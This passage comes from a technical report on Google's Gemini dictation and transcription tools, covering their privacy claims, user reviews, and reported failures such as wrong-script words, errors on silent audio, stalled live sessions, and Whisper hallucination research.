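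The other is voice input for Gemini in Chrome on Android phones. Sudhanshu K (2026), in *Google is preparing support for Gemini voice input on Chrome for Android*, found a hidden setting for it in late September in Chrome Canary, the browser's earliest test version, but the setting didn't do anything yet. It is for talking to the assistant, whereas Google's plan covers every text field, such as comment boxes and search forms. The two could share a model, since Google also wants people to dictate prompts to Gemini in Chrome, but a setting that doesn't work is weak evidence of that.

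### What happens to the audio

When Google announced Rambler, Brooks wrote that the company uses the audio only to transcribe in real time and that it "is not stored or saved". El.kz's *Google adds Gemini-powered dictation to Gboard* reports that Ben Greenwood, Google's director of Android Core Experiences, said processing takes place partly on the phone and partly in the cloud. The polished transcriptions depend on Google's servers, so Siddiqui's description of Rambler as using "on-device AI" is incomplete. Someone who doesn't want their voice to leave the phone could turn off its internet connection before dictating and accept the simpler offline text.

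The promise covers audio, but Google also handles text. When a user asks Rambler to make a message more polite, the software needs the message as well as the spoken request. Brooks doesn't say how long Google keeps that text or whether Google trains models on it. Rambler also saves some words in its dictionary, although these may stay on the phone.

"Not stored" isn't true of all dictation in Gboard. According to a version of Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better* from before Rambler's launch, Gboard can save recordings and transcripts on the phone, where the user can delete them. Gboard may also ask people who dictate to donate short pieces of audio. If they agree, Google stores these on its servers and uses them to improve speech recognition for everyone. Google would need to say whether the same settings apply to Rambler.

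On the Mac and in Antigravity, the screen's contents may be more sensitive than the dictated words. A manager dictating a harmless email might have a spreadsheet of salaries open beside it. Both products ask for permission before using the screen's contents, but Google didn't say in its launch announcement how long it keeps this information or whether it uses it for training.

Google doesn't use content from paying Gemini API customers to improve its products, but that policy doesn't cover how long Google keeps their audio. A company that builds a dictation app therefore can't simply repeat Google's promise about Rambler, and should check the terms of the service it uses.

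### What reviewers found

The most detailed account of Rambler comes from Colin Hughes, a former BBC producer who campaigns for better technology for disabled people and depends heavily on voice input. In Aestumanda's *Rambler is the reason I bought a Pixel 11 Pro*, Hughes describes using it every day for a week, mostly while wearing a ventilation mask over the nose. Each morning and evening, Hughes dictated a WhatsApp update to each parent. The messages were "close to perfect almost every time", and many needed no changes. Hughes found Rambler clearly better than Apple's Voice Control and the dictation in a test version of iOS 27.

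Hughes also dictated messages in English and then said "Make that Polish" to translate them for a carer. This avoided the need for a separate translation app. But a person who doesn't read Polish can't check the result, so a translation error could go unnoticed.

Hughes's first main complaint was that, without live text, nothing during dictation showed whether the microphone was working or the phone had badly misheard something. The second was that Rambler had dropped a hands-free command. Users of the older system on Pixel phones could say "send", but Hughes now had to touch the screen. Most people would hardly notice the extra tap, but it could stop someone who can't use their hands from sending a message without help. A benchmark of word errors would not measure this problem.

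Other reviewers liked the feature for similar reasons. After a week with Rambler, Droid Life's reviewer was using it heavily for long messages but thought it made less sense for short ones. Li tried it only briefly and found it took some getting used to, but thought the spoken edits "could be powerful". In November, Kellen (2026) wrote in *Pixel 10 Got the Pixel 11's Best Feature This Week* that Droid Life's staff were using voice typing more than ever. Brunelle, a user, objected in *Gboard's Rambler Rewrites Your Intent* that Rambler changes what people are saying and takes away some of their control over it. Leong's article on the Mac app is a news report, so it offers no comparable evidence of how well dictation works there.

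These accounts are good evidence that some people find Rambler useful in daily life. Droid Life also reported that one Pixel 11 owner called it the "tipping point" for using voice typing by default. People rarely change a habit like that for a feature that constantly gets their words wrong. But indifferent owners are less likely to write about it, and Hughes had bought the phone largely for Rambler.

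They can't show how often Rambler makes serious mistakes, and Google hasn't published error rates for any of these products. Hughes sent about 28 messages to family in the week. Suppose that Rambler dropped or changed something important in one message out of 50. The chance of seeing no such error in 28 messages would still be 57%:

(49 ÷ 50)²⁸ ≈ 0.57

Someone who sent that many messages every week for a year would get about 29 with an important error, and might not notice them all. To measure the error rate, a reviewer would have to record each message on a second device and compare the recording with Rambler's text. None of these reviewers describes doing that.

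## Failures reported by developers and users

By 10 September 2026, about two weeks after the release, users had reported words in the wrong alphabet, an error on silent audio, and live sessions that stopped returning text. Such reports can show that a failure happens, but not how often.

Google may have fixed some of these faults since. Its release notes for the Gemini API list no change to either transcription model between the launch and 13 October. But the notes mostly announce new models and features, so a bug fix might not appear there.

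### Foreign letters in a Slovak transcript

The most detailed complaint about accuracy comes from a Slovak user who drafts articles and emails by voice. In *Feedback on gemini-3.5-transcribe and Comparison with General Gemini Models on STT Accuracy*, the user says they set the model to English, Slovak and Czech but still found words in a foreign script, which looked like Cyrillic or perhaps Greek. They estimated that this happened five to eight times in a recording of about six minutes.

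At 150 words a minute, six minutes of speech is about 900 words. If each incident affected one word, eight of them would add 0.9 percentage points to the word error rate:

8 ÷ 900 = 0.9%

A tester who looked only at the total could easily miss this, but a reader would notice every case. Someone who doesn't know the script would have to listen to the recording again to identify the word.

The user also found a Slovak word written in Czech, although they had spoken only Slovak, and other words spelled as they sound. They considered Chirp 3 worse overall but slightly better at distinguishing the two languages. Google's general Gemini models gave them the best results, though these tended to either keep every slip of the tongue or summarize the text. The post includes no audio or transcripts, and nobody had replied by 10 September.

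The user guessed that the new model either wasn't a large language model or was one so small that it behaved like an older network. The first guess conflicts with the model card, which says the model is based on Gemini 3 Pro. The second is possible, since Google hasn't published the model's size. But foreign letters aren't a sign of an old design, because recognizers that use language models produce them too.

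In *Are you speaking my languages?*, Kim, Joshi and colleagues (2026) measured this failure in a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite that Google had trained further for speech recognition. They used real questions to an AI assistant, mostly 5 to 20 words long. A transcript failed if it contained any character from outside the expected set, though they always allowed basic Latin letters because brand names are common. They ran the model with no language hint, with the right language as a hint, with a wrong one, and with both. The table shows the share of transcripts that failed.

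| Language spoken (wrong hint) | No hint | Right language | Right and wrong | Wrong language only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German (Dutch) | 2.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| French (Spanish) | 2.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Korean (Japanese) | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 3.5% |
| Japanese (Korean) | 6.7% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 40.8% |

The right language hint prevented most of the failures. Adding a second language to the hint usually did little harm, but Japanese speakers got worse results with Japanese and Korean together than with no hint. Kim and colleagues didn't test Slovak or Czech, but users whose recordings contain only Slovak could try naming Slovak alone.

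The Slovak user's experience seems much worse than the German and French results. If the six-minute recording consisted of 12-word questions, it would contain 75 of them, and foreign letters in five to eight would be a failure rate of 7% to 11%. The comparison is rough because it sets one person's estimate against a controlled test of an older model. But Google Cloud marks both Slovak and Czech as experimental, so weaker results are plausible.

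One possible cause is that related languages share many words. The Slovak word for water, "voda", sounds much like the Ukrainian "вода". If the model doesn't clearly identify the language, it may write the word in the wrong alphabet.

Google could forbid Cyrillic letters when a developer lists only languages that don't use them, but a strict rule would cause errors if the list was wrong or the speaker switched languages. Kim and colleagues saw a similar problem with one-word English recordings. When they told the model to transcribe "in" the wrong language, 22.5% of the transcripts contained foreign characters. When they said only that the speech might contain that language and others, 2.0% did.

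LiveKit, which sells tools for building voice assistants and offers the live model to its customers, says in its documentation that the model detects the language "only from the set you give it". That is stricter than the "bias" that Google's live guide describes. The Slovak report fits Google's description better, so language codes may not reliably keep other languages out. LiveKit's list of supported languages includes Czech but not Slovak.

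Similar complaints predate this model. In *Why is Gemini API Transcribing English into Other Languages?*, a thread about earlier Gemini models, one user couldn't get reliable Slovenian transcripts even after telling the model that both speakers spoke only Slovenian. In *Inconsistent transcripts language when using Gemini realtime model (gemini-live-2.5-flash-native-audio)*, another developer set a Gemini 2.5 voice model to American English but sometimes got text in other languages.

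A program can catch the most obvious cases by scanning a Slovak transcript for Cyrillic or Greek letters and marking those passages for a person to check. It would miss most Slovak words written in Czech, because the two alphabets are nearly the same.

### Silence and noise

On launch day, a Hacker News user asked whether the new model had the same problem as Chirp. They said that, given noise or an empty recording, Chirp wrote "I don't know. I don't know. I don't know." until the request timed out after about ten minutes. They had gone back to OpenAI's Whisper for accurate timestamps and used Gemini Flash to correct the text.

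Another user replied that they had tested the new model "pretty heavily" with noise and with no audio, because invented text would be very harmful in their product. They found no invented text, but they did find that exactly 20 seconds of silence could cause a 403 error. A server usually sends this error when the sender lacks permission, so a developer who got one might waste time checking the account instead of the recording.

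This is encouraging, but the user didn't say how many recordings they tried or which model version they used. If they tried 100 and the model invented text in 3% of such recordings, they would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

The version matters because the live one uses voice activity detection, software that detects whether anyone is speaking. If this software removes the silence first, the transcription model never receives it.

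### Why recognizers write words nobody said

A CTC decoder can label every stretch of silence with a blank and produce an empty transcript. Whisper's decoder generates text more like a chatbot does and has no blank label. Zolkepli (2026) explains in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that the decoder can produce an empty transcript only by ending it immediately, which it does badly.

If the audio contains no speech, Whisper predicts each word almost entirely from the words it has already written. After "thank you for", the most likely next word may be "watching", because many online videos end that way. Repetition probably has a similar cause. After three sentences of "I don't know", a fourth may be more likely than the end of the transcript.

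Training data makes this worse because developers usually cut recordings down to the parts that contain speech, so a model rarely sees an example in which the correct transcript is empty. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips that caused long repetitions or produced words where a voice detector found no speech. Such failures appeared in 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, which consists of podcasts and YouTube videos cut to the speech, and in 54.70% of clips from AudioSet, which consists of YouTube clips not cut this way.

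The best-known study of the harm is *Careless Whisper*, which Koenecke and colleagues published in 2024. They used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. According to Zolkepli's summary, about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful because they described violence, made false associations or implied false authority.

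Whisper invented text more often for people who paused longer, and long pauses are a symptom of aphasia. The average rate of 1% therefore understates the risk for some people who may most need an accurate record, such as stroke patients talking to a doctor.

The rate is much higher when a recording contains no speech, but the figures vary widely. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Barański and colleagues in which Whisper Large v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. Zolkepli found that the same model produced words for 61.9% of silent clips and 97.0% of music clips. When a lone full stop also counted as a failure, the model failed on every clip.

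The choice of sounds and the definition of a failure can therefore change the result greatly, so a failure rate for Google's model would mean little unless the tester ran rival models on the same clips. Zolkepli's silence test also had only 42 clips and left out one of Whisper's usual safeguards, which retries a transcript that looks faulty.

One remedy is to train a model on music, noise and silence with empty transcripts. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had included such sounds:

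| Measure | Whisper Large v3 | Malay version |
|---|---|---|
| Silent clips with invented words | 61.9% | 16.7% |
| Music clips with invented words | 97.0% | 31.0% |
| Other non-speech clips with invented words | 89.9% | 9.3% |
| Spoken phrases recognized | 69.8% | 41.1% |
| WER on English audiobooks | 3.5% | 10.6% |

The Malay version invented far less text but missed many phrases that people had said. Some of these misses, especially in English, probably occurred because it is specialized in Malay. But Zolkepli argues that it had also learned to write less in general, rather than to tell speech from silence.

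To correct this, Zolkepli collected phrases that Whisper tends to hallucinate and recorded them with synthetic voices. The training data then included music with an empty transcript and clips in which a voice really said "thank you for watching". Zolkepli trained 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data included these spoken examples. The model trained with them output fewer words on real recordings without voices in 31 pairs, and recognized more spoken phrases in 32.

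The best model produced words for 2.4% of silent clips and recognized 82.7% of the phrases. It still produced words for 47.8% of the real recordings without voices, compared with 99.9% for the original Whisper.

Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, tried to reduce Whisper's hallucinations without retraining the model. They found that activity in its encoder already differed between recordings that led to invented text and those that didn't. By adjusting that activity, they cut Whisper Large v3's hallucination rate on non-speech audio from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. Whisper therefore seems to have some of the information it needs to avoid inventing text, but its decoder doesn't use it well.

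Newer recognizers may have the same fault, because developers often use Whisper's transcripts as training data. They usually filter out invented transcripts first, but Zolkepli argues that the new model then never learns that the sounds behind them should produce no text. Nvidia added non-speech audio when it trained its Canary-1B-v2 model, partly to prevent this.

These experiments all used versions of Whisper, which dates from 2022, so their rates don't apply to Gemini 3.5 Transcribe. Google lists hallucinations among its model's limitations. Training can change the rate a lot, as the Malay version shows, but Google doesn't say whether it trained its model on silence or noise.

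The trade-off in Zolkepli's results also matters for anyone repeating the Hacker News user's test, because a recognizer that never wrote anything would pass it. A better test would mix silent recordings with short, quiet remarks, such as a patient murmuring "yes" after a long pause, and count both invented and missed words.

### Live sessions that stop returning text

In *Gemini-3.5-transcribe-live sessions stay connected but silently stop returning transcripts*, a developer describes an app that ran two live sessions at once, one for each channel of a stereo recording. Occasionally, one or both sessions stopped returning anything, although the connection stayed open, the app kept sending audio, and no error appeared. When one session stalled, the other often carried on normally. Restarting the stalled session fixed the problem immediately.

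The developer had looked for causes on their own side. The microphone was still picking up sound, no audio was waiting in a queue, and all 40 test messages sent over the network got a reply. The connection was slow but steady, with a round trip of about 279 milliseconds.

Payal, a forum member whose role isn't given in the thread, suggested that the app might be reading the wrong part of the server's response for the transcript. Payal's other suggestion was that voice activity detection might be filtering out silence and artificial tones while keeping the connection open, as it should.

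The developer answered that the app already read the correct part, and posted code to show it. During a stall, the server sent no responses, so there was nothing to misread. The first explanation also fits poorly with an intermittent fault, because an app that read the wrong part would never show any text. The developer replied to the second explanation that people were speaking during the stalls. This rules out real silence, but a detector could still have mistaken speech for silence, a fault that a restart might also fix.

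The developer asked for a session number that Google could use to trace the fault. By 1 September, the thread contained no answer to the request and no fix.

Other developers have reported similar stalls with related Google models. One had long delays with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate on the free tier but couldn't reproduce them with a paid account, according to *Gemini-3.5-live-translate-preview started having long audio and text translation delays*. As with the transcription stalls, the connection stayed open and no error appeared. The developer whose transcription sessions stalled didn't say whether they had a paid account, so the free tier's limits could be involved in both cases.

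In *Live API Input Transcription Stops After ~100 Chunks Despite Audio Processing Continuing*, a user of a Gemini 2.5 voice assistant reports that its transcript stopped when someone spoke for more than about 15 seconds. The assistant could still answer questions about what the person said after the transcript stopped, so the audio was still reaching the model. In *Gemini Live API*, another developer reports that transcripts arrived late or not at all during 20 to 40 seconds of continuous speech, even with Google's example program.

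These models all use the same kind of live connection, so the fault may lie in Google's shared service rather than in Gemini 3.5 Transcribe. But similar symptoms can have different causes, and none of these threads establishes the cause.

A stall without an error is worse than a dropped connection, because the app gets no signal to reconnect. A deaf person following live captions might think the speaker had paused. Developers can reduce the risk by restarting a session when the microphone picks up speech but no text has arrived for several seconds. To avoid losing words, the app should also keep the most recent audio and send it again after the restart. Google's audio format uses 32,000 bytes a second, so ten seconds would take only 320 kilobytes. Resending audio might make some words appear twice, and the app would have to remove the duplicates.
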